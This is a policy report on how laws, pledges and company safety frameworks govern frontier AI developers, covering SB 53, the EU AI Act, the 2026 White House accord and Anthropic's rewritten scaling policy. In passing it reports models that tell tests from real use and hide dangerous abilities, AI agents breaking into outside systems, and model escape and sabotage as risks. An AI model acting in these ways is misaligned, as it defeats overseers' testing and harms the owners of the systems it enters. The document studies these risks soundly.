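# Regulatory challenges facing frontier AI developers and how they shape safety commitments

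## Frontier developers, their safety frameworks and the rules that apply to them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, whereas older AI tools each did one job. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models. There are only a handful, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Since 2023 these companies have published documents setting out how they will keep their models from causing a catastrophe, and governments have begun to turn parts of those documents into law. The European Union has binding rules, and California, New York and Illinois have passed their own. In late November 2026, the Baker McKenzie lawyer Jonathan Tam described the US federal government as still relying mostly on voluntary safeguards, with several stricter bills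 waiting in Congress.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks. The American state bills all use about the same threshold, while the EU adds broader harms such as large-scale manipulation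 and violations of rights.

### Where legislators draw the line

The "most capable" models are hard to define in a statute because capability is difficult to measure and companies want to know before training starts whether a law will apply to the resulting model. Legislators have therefore settled on a proxy, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This total is abbreviated as FLOPs, which is also used for operations per second.

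California's threshold is 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. The EU's threshold is a tenth of that, 10^25, so a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train is subject to the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models but not to California's law.

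In California, crossing the threshold automatically brings a model under the rules. In the EU, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, it creates a presumption that the model has "high impact capabilities" and so poses "systemic risk", the category that carries extra safety duties. A company can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not justify it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also place a smaller model in the category if it judges the model equally capable.

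California also applies a revenue test. Every frontier developer there must report serious incidents and publish basic information about a new model, but only a "large" one must write, publish and follow a safety framework. A developer is large if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but a revenue test can miss an AI company that spends billions before it sells much. Anthropic's proposal for federal rules, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), addresses this by covering a developer of very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

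Critics of SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, argued that a fixed threshold for computing operations could catch routine development and miss smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Technical change has strengthened this criticism. The second *International AI Safety Report* found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). California's current count includes the later training but not the computing used to produce answers.

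The European Commission can amend its threshold through secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the state's definitions, though only the legislature can change them. The exact thresholds probably matter little to the largest companies, but they matter more to the companies that reach them next. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff from the evaluation organisation METR (Kodama and Chen, 2026), treats OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as subject to both the Californian and the European rules.

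### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer explains how it assesses catastrophic risk and what it does when a model becomes dangerous. It usually has four parts. A capability threshold describes an ability that would make a model dangerous. An evaluation tests for that ability. A safeguard is a protection the developer applies once a model reaches the threshold, such as a filter that blocks questions about weapons, or tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). The consequence is what follows if the safeguard is not ready, such as a delay or a restricted release. The strongest consequence is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models until the safeguards exist.

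Together, these parts form an if-then commitment. A hypothetical one might read, "If our tests cannot rule out that a model would give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon, we will release it only with filters that block such help and with security that would stop a criminal group from stealing the weights." Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did something similar in 2025, releasing models with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out this kind of help.

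Small choices of wording can greatly change what a framework requires. Under "cannot rule out", the developer has to show that a dangerous ability is absent, whereas "if the model has the ability" lets a release go ahead while the evidence is still unclear. The evidence is often unclear, partly because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues also found, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. A company can weaken its framework a great deal without changing its thresholds, by softening what it must do when a model reaches one. It can also promise safeguards before public release but say little about internal deployment, the company's own use of a model, which may begin months earlier or never lead to a release.

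Safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice and remain voluntary in most of the world. According to the same report, twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. When California's legislators passed SB 53 that September, they found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The law lists the topics that a large developer's framework must cover and leaves the thresholds and safeguards to the company. It also makes the framework's commitments enforceable, so a pledge that was voluntary in 2024 can be binding in 2026 with the same wording. Kodama and Chen explain that a developer that breaks a commitment in its own framework now risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

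### The other mechanisms

Safety frameworks are one of six mechanisms that recur in the cases. The mechanisms differ mainly in who does the checking and whether anyone outside the company can stop the company.

- A voluntary pledge is a public promise, usually to a government, with no legal penalty for breaking it, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that leading AI companies signed in Seoul in May 2024.
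- A published framework gives outsiders a written standard against which to compare a company's conduct.
- An incident report informs a public authority that something has gone wrong, within a deadline that for most critical safety incidents (the events SB 53 requires developers to report) is 15 days in California, against 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act.
- A third-party audit is an outside body's check on whether a developer follows its own framework or the law, which Illinois requires and California and New York do not, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out.
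- A government test gives public experts access to a model, often before release, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has under agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.
- A power to block a release allows an authority to keep a model off the market, and the European Commission's *Article 93* page sets out a version of it under which the Commission may request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

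US federal law grants no general power of the last kind, though several bills would create one. Under Anthropic's draft, only the Department of Commerce could use the power, and only by asking a federal judge to halt a model that poses a near-term catastrophic risk.

### Four kinds of regulatory uncertainty

The rules are rarely settled when a frontier AI developer decides which safety commitments to make. The developer faces four kinds of uncertainty, which do not all influence its decision in the same direction.

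Frontier developers may not know whether a proposed rule will become law. California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require frontier developers to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside verification. It was introduced on 23 July 2026 and was still waiting for a committee hearing in mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. By 1 December, its Democratic co-author was reworking it and might go ahead without her Republican partner, according to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. While such a bill is pending, a company can prepare for it, lobby over it or wait.

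SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but ten months later *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still listed three choices as open for California: which companies the policy should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the information they receive about incidents. A cautious company may respond to this uncertainty by disclosing more than the law requires. It may equally commit itself to less, since it could later break any specific promise it makes.

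The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but Legal 500's *Global AI Regulation* (2026) records that the Commission's AI Office began to exercise its main enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. For a year, no regulator could penalise companies for breaching those duties. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for a large developer. For a company with revenue in the tens of billions, the embarrassment of a public finding may well do more damage than the fine.

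State AI laws may not survive federal opposition. An executive order of December 2025 created a federal task force to challenge them in court and outlined limits on funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous. Congress could go further through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The House package from which the FRONTIER Act came included a clause overriding state laws on how companies build models. The clause would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. The version now in preparation would reportedly override only state laws weaker than the federal one. A company that expects a state law to be struck down or overridden has less reason to organise itself around that law, unless it expects a similar federal law to replace it.

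### How a rule can change a commitment

Companies sometimes act in anticipation of a rule. A developer that already publishes a framework loses little when publication becomes compulsory, and has a better chance of seeing its own version written into law. Anthropic proposed a model transparency framework while American states were debating their bills, and CSIS notes that the company openly addressed it to legislators. Signs of such anticipation are a promise that resembles the text of a bill pending at the time, or a company's own statement that it wanted to shape the outcome.

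Compliance with an existing rule seems easier to identify, because the document cites the statute, covers the required topics and appears by the deadline. But a company can comply while changing very little. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed and that the more modest ones, which mirrored what companies were already doing, became law. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement. Where legislators have copied industry practice, companies have shaped the rule at least as much as it has shaped them, and only comparing their documents from before and after the law can show what it added.

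The absence of a rule can also affect a developer's safety commitments. If one developer pauses training because its safeguards are not ready, it loses customers and research time, and the danger remains because its rivals carry on. This is a collective-action problem, in which each party gains by not restraining itself, although all would be better off if everyone showed restraint. A company may therefore loosen a promise and explain that no law holds its competitors to the same standard. That explanation is plausible, but also convenient for the company. It implies that the company would have kept its promise under a binding rule, which nobody can test until such a rule exists.

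Competition, incidents and investors can each produce the same changes without regulation. A developer may drop a burdensome promise because a rival has released a better model, tighten its security after a break-in, or publish a risk assessment because shareholders want one before investing more. Some events also prompt both governments and companies to act. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then briefly explored government review of the most capable models before release, but in June it settled for a voluntary scheme. If another developer strengthened its testing promises that spring, it could have been reacting to Mythos or to the White House, and the dates alone would not show which.

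The same questions therefore apply to each of the nine cases that follow. What did the developer promise before and after the rule appeared? Which of the four doubts applied to the rule at the time? Did the developer anticipate the rule, comply with it or point to its absence? Would competition, an incident or investor pressure explain the change just as well?

### Main rules and pledges, 2023 to December 2026

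| Date | Rule or pledge | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Voluntary pledge |
| October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | No longer in force; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary pledge |
| June 2024 | EU AI Act | In force; enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 |
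| September 2024 | California SB 1047 | Never became law; governor's veto |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Optional to sign; one way of showing compliance with the AI Act |
| September 2025 | California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Law; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| December 2025 | US executive order on a national AI policy framework | In force |
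| June 2026 | US framework for government access to models before release | Voluntary |
| Mid-2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Law; annual audits begin in 2028 |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House, under revision |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary pledge |

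## Pledges to governments, from the White House commitments of 2023 to the accord of 2026

Voluntary pledges to governments are the lightest of the six mechanisms. The White House obtained broad safety pledges from AI companies in 2023 and 2026, and narrower ones on image-based sexual abuse in 2024. Companies made further pledges at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Researchers have checked the 2023 and Seoul pledges, and their results give some idea of what to expect from the 2026 accord, whose first deadlines fall at the end of December.

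### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. They would share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect the weights of unreleased models, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, to report publicly on what their models could and could not do, to research risks to society, and to work on problems such as climate change and cancer detection. The commitments were meant to last until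 regulation on the same subjects came into force, and they remained in place after President Biden's executive order on AI ended.

The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company well behind the leaders could therefore have signed it and kept releasing models to which the commitments didn't apply. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

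The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were narrower. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks, and to hold back a model if it could not bring the risks below its own thresholds. The signatories came from more countries than in 2023 and included Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China. The main promise was also easier to check, because anyone could see whether a company had published a framework.

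### How far companies kept the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators covering whether the company has cybersecurity practices for the weights, has a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and limits which employees can reach the weights. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed in 76 percent of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

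The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Amazon and Meta each scored 67 percent, and Apple came last with 13.

Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and none scored above two-thirds. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in their abstract and 22.9 percent in their results. Only the lower figure can be right, because five companies scoring at most two-thirds each cannot bring the average across 16 above 21 percent. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws scored second lowest, at 34 percent. This is surprising, because a company that offers such rewards has good reason to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, based on their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, now the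 Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Some of the high scores mean little. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to do anyway to sell them. Marking AI-generated content scored 92 percent, but half the signatories passed automatically because they made no models that produce sound or images. The other eight averaged 84 percent, still the best result for any commitment.

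It's hard to credit the pledge itself with much of this. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent and the eight that signed in September averaged 45, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, also had the six highest scores. We would expect this pattern if the White House had largely written down what the leading companies were already doing. But nobody scored the same companies before they signed, so the scores can't show whether the pledge changed what they did.

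### What the Seoul frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve signatories had published a framework after the Seoul summit and six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The summit does not explain why Anthropic and OpenAI have frameworks, since both already had them in 2023. It better explains the frameworks of companies such as Naver, G42 and Nvidia, which had published nothing of the kind before.

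The researchers, who work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, then scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They derived the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four headings: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Anthropic's May 2025 policy scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI's framework with 33. G42 came third with 24 percent, but the researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped to write its framework. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8.

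The researchers call their benchmark aspirational, and AI companies have had a few years to develop what aviation developed over decades, so a score of 34 percent is less of a failure than it sounds. It is more useful to compare companies with what their rivals have already put in writing. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Technical difficulty can't fully explain that gap, since some competitor has already made each of those promises.

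The typical company falls furthest short of this composite in governance, where the median score is 20 percent and the composite's is 75. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Most do not mention a senior executive responsible for risk, and only Anthropic's describes such a role in any detail.

Other weaknesses are common across the industry. Almost no framework includes a process for discovering kinds of risk the company has not already listed. All twelve frameworks scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk the company will accept, often because they rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. For the risk that a model escapes human control, companies mostly describe research they hope to do rather than safeguards they will apply.

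Many frameworks are vaguest about major steps such as pausing development. They use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and leave unclear who makes the final decision. Several measure risk relative to what competitors have released, so one company's lower standard can justify another's. The wording of many frameworks would therefore permit a company to release a dangerous model despite the Seoul promise to hold it back. Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that weakened earlier commitments without any published reason, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

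### What scores for public documents cannot show

Both studies measure what companies publish, and a company's conduct can be better or worse than its documents. Only the item on public reporting in the 2023 commitments obliged companies to publish anything. A company that scored zero on weight security may have excellent security and good reasons to keep the details from potential thieves. The eleven zeros therefore show that the public had no evidence that the weights were protected, but they do not show that the weights were exposed.

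The opposite error is also possible. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a published summary of a model's tests and limits), although its framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results. The draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version. Grok 4 exceeded those thresholds in cybersecurity tests.

A scorer must also decide what counts as keeping a vague promise. Wang and colleagues credited Meta with protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Rankings also depend on the evidence used. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework contains firmer wording. AI Lab Watch, a project that also looks at wider safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta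 5 percent.

Neither study can show whether a safeguard works. A company can score well for setting a threshold that is far too high, or for promising an audit by a firm that lacks the expertise to do it. Someone with access to the company's records and systems would have to check, and neither the 2023 nor the Seoul commitments provided for that.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The White House also calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence. An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. The signing followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, most notably those of the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

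The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google's parent Alphabet, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. All of these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but not in 2026.

The accord sets out four "layers of controls and audits", which Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists in full:

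1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not break into computer systems or use them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
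3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a further passage, which says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

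The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. It also had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. According to CNA, the White House then announced these milestones:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
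- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January 2027, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the accord.

The order of these steps is awkward, because the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably audit against. The controls must monitor models around certain "critical areas", which nobody has yet fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site Semafor. The wording for the board meeting is also weaker than for the other steps, since a company can aim for a date and miss it without breaking its word.

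### How the accord compares with the 2023 commitments

| | White House commitments, 2023 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies in three rounds | Six companies |
| Subject | Eight topics, from weight security to watermarks | Internal controls and three layers of checks on them |
| Stage of development | Mainly before public release | Training and deployment |
| Outside check on compliance | None | An auditor or evaluator that each company hires |
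| Public reporting | Capabilities, limits and safety tests | None promised |
| Deadlines | None | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Legal penalty | None | None |

The accord is more specific about who inside a company is responsible. Stelling and colleagues found gaps in most frameworks, including in internal audit and board oversight, and a company that carries out the accord in earnest would fill several of them. The accord also covers training, which matters because some of the summer's incidents involved models their developers had not yet released.

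The 2026 accord is less specific about what the controls must achieve. The 2023 text named the security of model weights and information sharing with governments, two of the areas with the weakest results, but the four layers mention neither. Under the third layer, the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A developer could therefore set a lax control, run it as designed and pass. These audits are also not backed by law, unlike those in Illinois.

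Each company also chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common or government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The auditor's reports go to the company's board committee, and the companies do not promise in the accord to publish them or send them to the government. The committee then reviews compliance with an agreement that the company's own chief executive may have signed.

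After scoring the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges be precise, suited to the companies that make them, and open to public verification. They suggested, for instance, that each company publish a report after six months on what it had done for each commitment. The accord is more precise than the 2023 commitments because it includes dates, and better suited to the companies making it because it focuses on those that train advanced models. But it may be harder to verify, since a researcher who scored it the same way could confirm that a company had named an auditor but might have nothing else to score.

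Some of the same companies have since promised more to other governments. In November 2026 ten AI companies, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral AI and OpenAI, joined Canada, France and four other countries in a "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, but the accord itself contains no promise to shut systems down. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China had not signed the Paris call, and it too has no clear means of enforcement. Signing does little to guarantee that a company will keep its promises. Mistral AI, for example, was among the companies that had not published the frameworks they promised at Seoul.

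### Arguments for and against the accord

Defenders present the accord as a feasible first step while legislation was stalled. Zuckerberg told reporters that it "isn't the only thing we will ever do". Congress was at an impasse, and Trump opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that technical progress had made earlier legislative proposals obsolete. A voluntary agreement can also be changed quickly, and it lets companies try different ways of auditing models before a statute fixes one of them. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard of self-regulation (Londono, 2026).

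Londono's reservations are interesting because Cato is generally wary of regulation. He asks what part the government should play in a scheme of self-regulation and how long the scheme will last. Both questions have become more pressing since he wrote in October. The task force now sets milestones with the companies, which gives officials influence over what the companies promise without the public procedure that a regulation would require. An agreement between a president and six executives also may not survive a change of president or executives. The 2023 commitments formally survived a change of president, but no body existed to keep asking the companies about them.

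A former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks, makes a more technical objection in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The law requires the terms of CFIUS's agreements with companies to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord's key sentence begins "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. The negotiator argues that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could prove that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. The companies use the firmer "will" only for their promise to hold regular meetings.

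This is a fair reading of that sentence, but the accord ends with a stronger one. After repeating that the controls are critical, the signatories add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. The December milestones are firmer still, because a company without an external auditor on 1 January 2027 will clearly have missed a date it agreed to.

The negotiator's other objection is harder to answer. The accord does not change the companies' commercial incentives, so the collective-action problem remains. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center concludes that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risk. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, reaches a similar judgement by comparing six ways of governing AI, including the EU AI Act and the US rules for medical devices.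 He rates voluntary commitments by frontier companies weakest in institutional design, although they are the arrangement that governs the most capable models. The ratings are his alone, and he offers his wider findings as hypotheses.

It is too early to know whether the accord has changed what companies do. If all six hire auditors by the deadline, the pledge will probably deserve some credit for the timing. But the companies might have decided to hire auditors anyway, because the summer's incidents gave them their own reasons to want better controls.

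### How a voluntary promise can become enforceable

A voluntary commitment can have legal consequences if it misleads customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a statute that bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under its long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company had a duty to do what it claimed to be doing.

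Suppose a developer tells business customers that an independent auditor checks its models' controls, but it has never hired one. Even though no rule required an auditor, the false claim may violate the FTC Act, because some customers might have chosen a different product had they known the truth. A first case of this kind usually ends in an order that requires the company to stop and sets conditions on its future conduct. Violating that order can bring large fines. Facebook's privacy promises led to an FTC order in 2012 and a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating it.

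Applying this to the accord would be difficult. A statement of what companies "believe" they "should" do is close to an opinion, and a missed deadline is not automatically a deception. The FTC would also have to show that a pledge signed at the White House mattered to consumers. The accord's opening reference to building trust "with customers and the public" might help it do so. A company would run a greater risk if it repeated the promise in its sales material or falsely claimed to have met a milestone.

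Deception law also discourages clear promises, because it punishes a company that breaks one but not a company that promised nothing. A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer "may consider" to "will", and Stelling and colleagues found such hedged language throughout the frameworks. They acknowledge that detailed commitments can expose a company to liability, but argue that this exposure is what makes it accountable. Voluntary pledges leave the incentive to be vague in place, whereas a legal duty to publish specific commitments would weaken it.

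On 30 September, the day after the signing, the FTC confirmed a probe of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, which it had opened in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official told ABC News, in *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), that the probe concerned alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. Since it began before the accord, it must have started from earlier statements or conduct.

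In October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, citing an Axios source, reports that they cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, and some of the companies' marketing materials. The request for marketing materials would make sense if investigators wanted to compare what the companies told customers with what happened internally, but the FTC has not explained its theory. The agency also reportedly plans to question senior executives at both companies.

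The FTC's independence is open to doubt. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House task force that is working with the signatories on the accord. Duball noticed that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but left out the FTC. State attorneys general do not depend on the White House and enforce their own consumer protection laws. Eight of them sued OpenAI under such laws the day before news of the subpoenas. When the FTC confirmed its probe, it did not say whether it had found any violation or what action might follow (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

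## Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause

AI companies also make promises in their own safety frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made one of the most demanding when it pledged not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, it replaced this pledge with narrower commitments and cited the lack of government action as one of its reasons, a connection companies rarely make so openly.

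### The old pledge and its escape clause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had such a framework. Its if-then commitments tied each dangerous capability to a set of safeguards, which Anthropic called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3, for example, was for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. It required filters on what users ask and what the model answers, as well as better protection of the model's weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined and hoped to define them once it knew more about models that capable.

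Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, which implied a commitment to pause.

But a footnote contained an escape clause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the website of the research organisation GovAI, describe how Anthropic broadened it. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards could now trigger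 the clause. Anthropic said it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

The idea of an escape clause came from METR, which had developed the concept of these policies in 2023 with Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0. METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, so it suggested that a company could continue in some circumstances if it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Using the clause would have warned the public, but Anthropic instead rewrote the policy before such circumstances arose.

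### What version 3.0 changed

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | A duty to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| Careless rivals | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival reaches a threshold without equivalent ones | Anthropic promises less from the start, and more if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful |
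| Protecting weights from hostile states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | First new threshold at a model that could replace an entry-level researcher | Single threshold at a model that could double the pace of AI progress |
| Risk assessment | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

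Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards but weakened its promises for future models, which are the models most likely to require a pause in development.

#### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets out the plans the company intends to carry out whatever its competitors do, alongside "ambitious industry-wide recommendations". Anthropic describes the recommendations as what all developers together would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and says it cannot commit to following them alone.

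For the most dangerous capabilities, Anthropic recommends much stronger protections than it guarantees for its own models. If a model could help a team of experts make a biological weapon far worse than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get around the model's filters or steal its weights. This would probably require Security Level 4, a standard from the think tank RAND for stopping theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early. The company therefore guarantees about the same strength of protection as it does for much less destructive weapons.

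Anthropic also changed its threshold for AI that does AI research. One threshold in the old policy was the ability to "fully automate" the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The new threshold is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year, which was already Anthropic's working definition of the next threshold up.

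Anthropic removed the pledge at a convenient time. Two weeks earlier, it had announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross the entry-level threshold, but that crossing it was getting harder to rule out and the judgement was more subjective than the company would like. However, Anthropic published a sabotage risk report on the model anyway, so it was already doing some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

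#### Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic added two kinds of public document to make up for the weaker promises. One, the Risk Report, explains what the company's models can do, what threats they pose, which safeguards are in place and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It covers every publicly released model and any internal model that poses significant additional risks, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale research without human direction. The coverage of internal models goes beyond many frameworks, which contain little about internal use.

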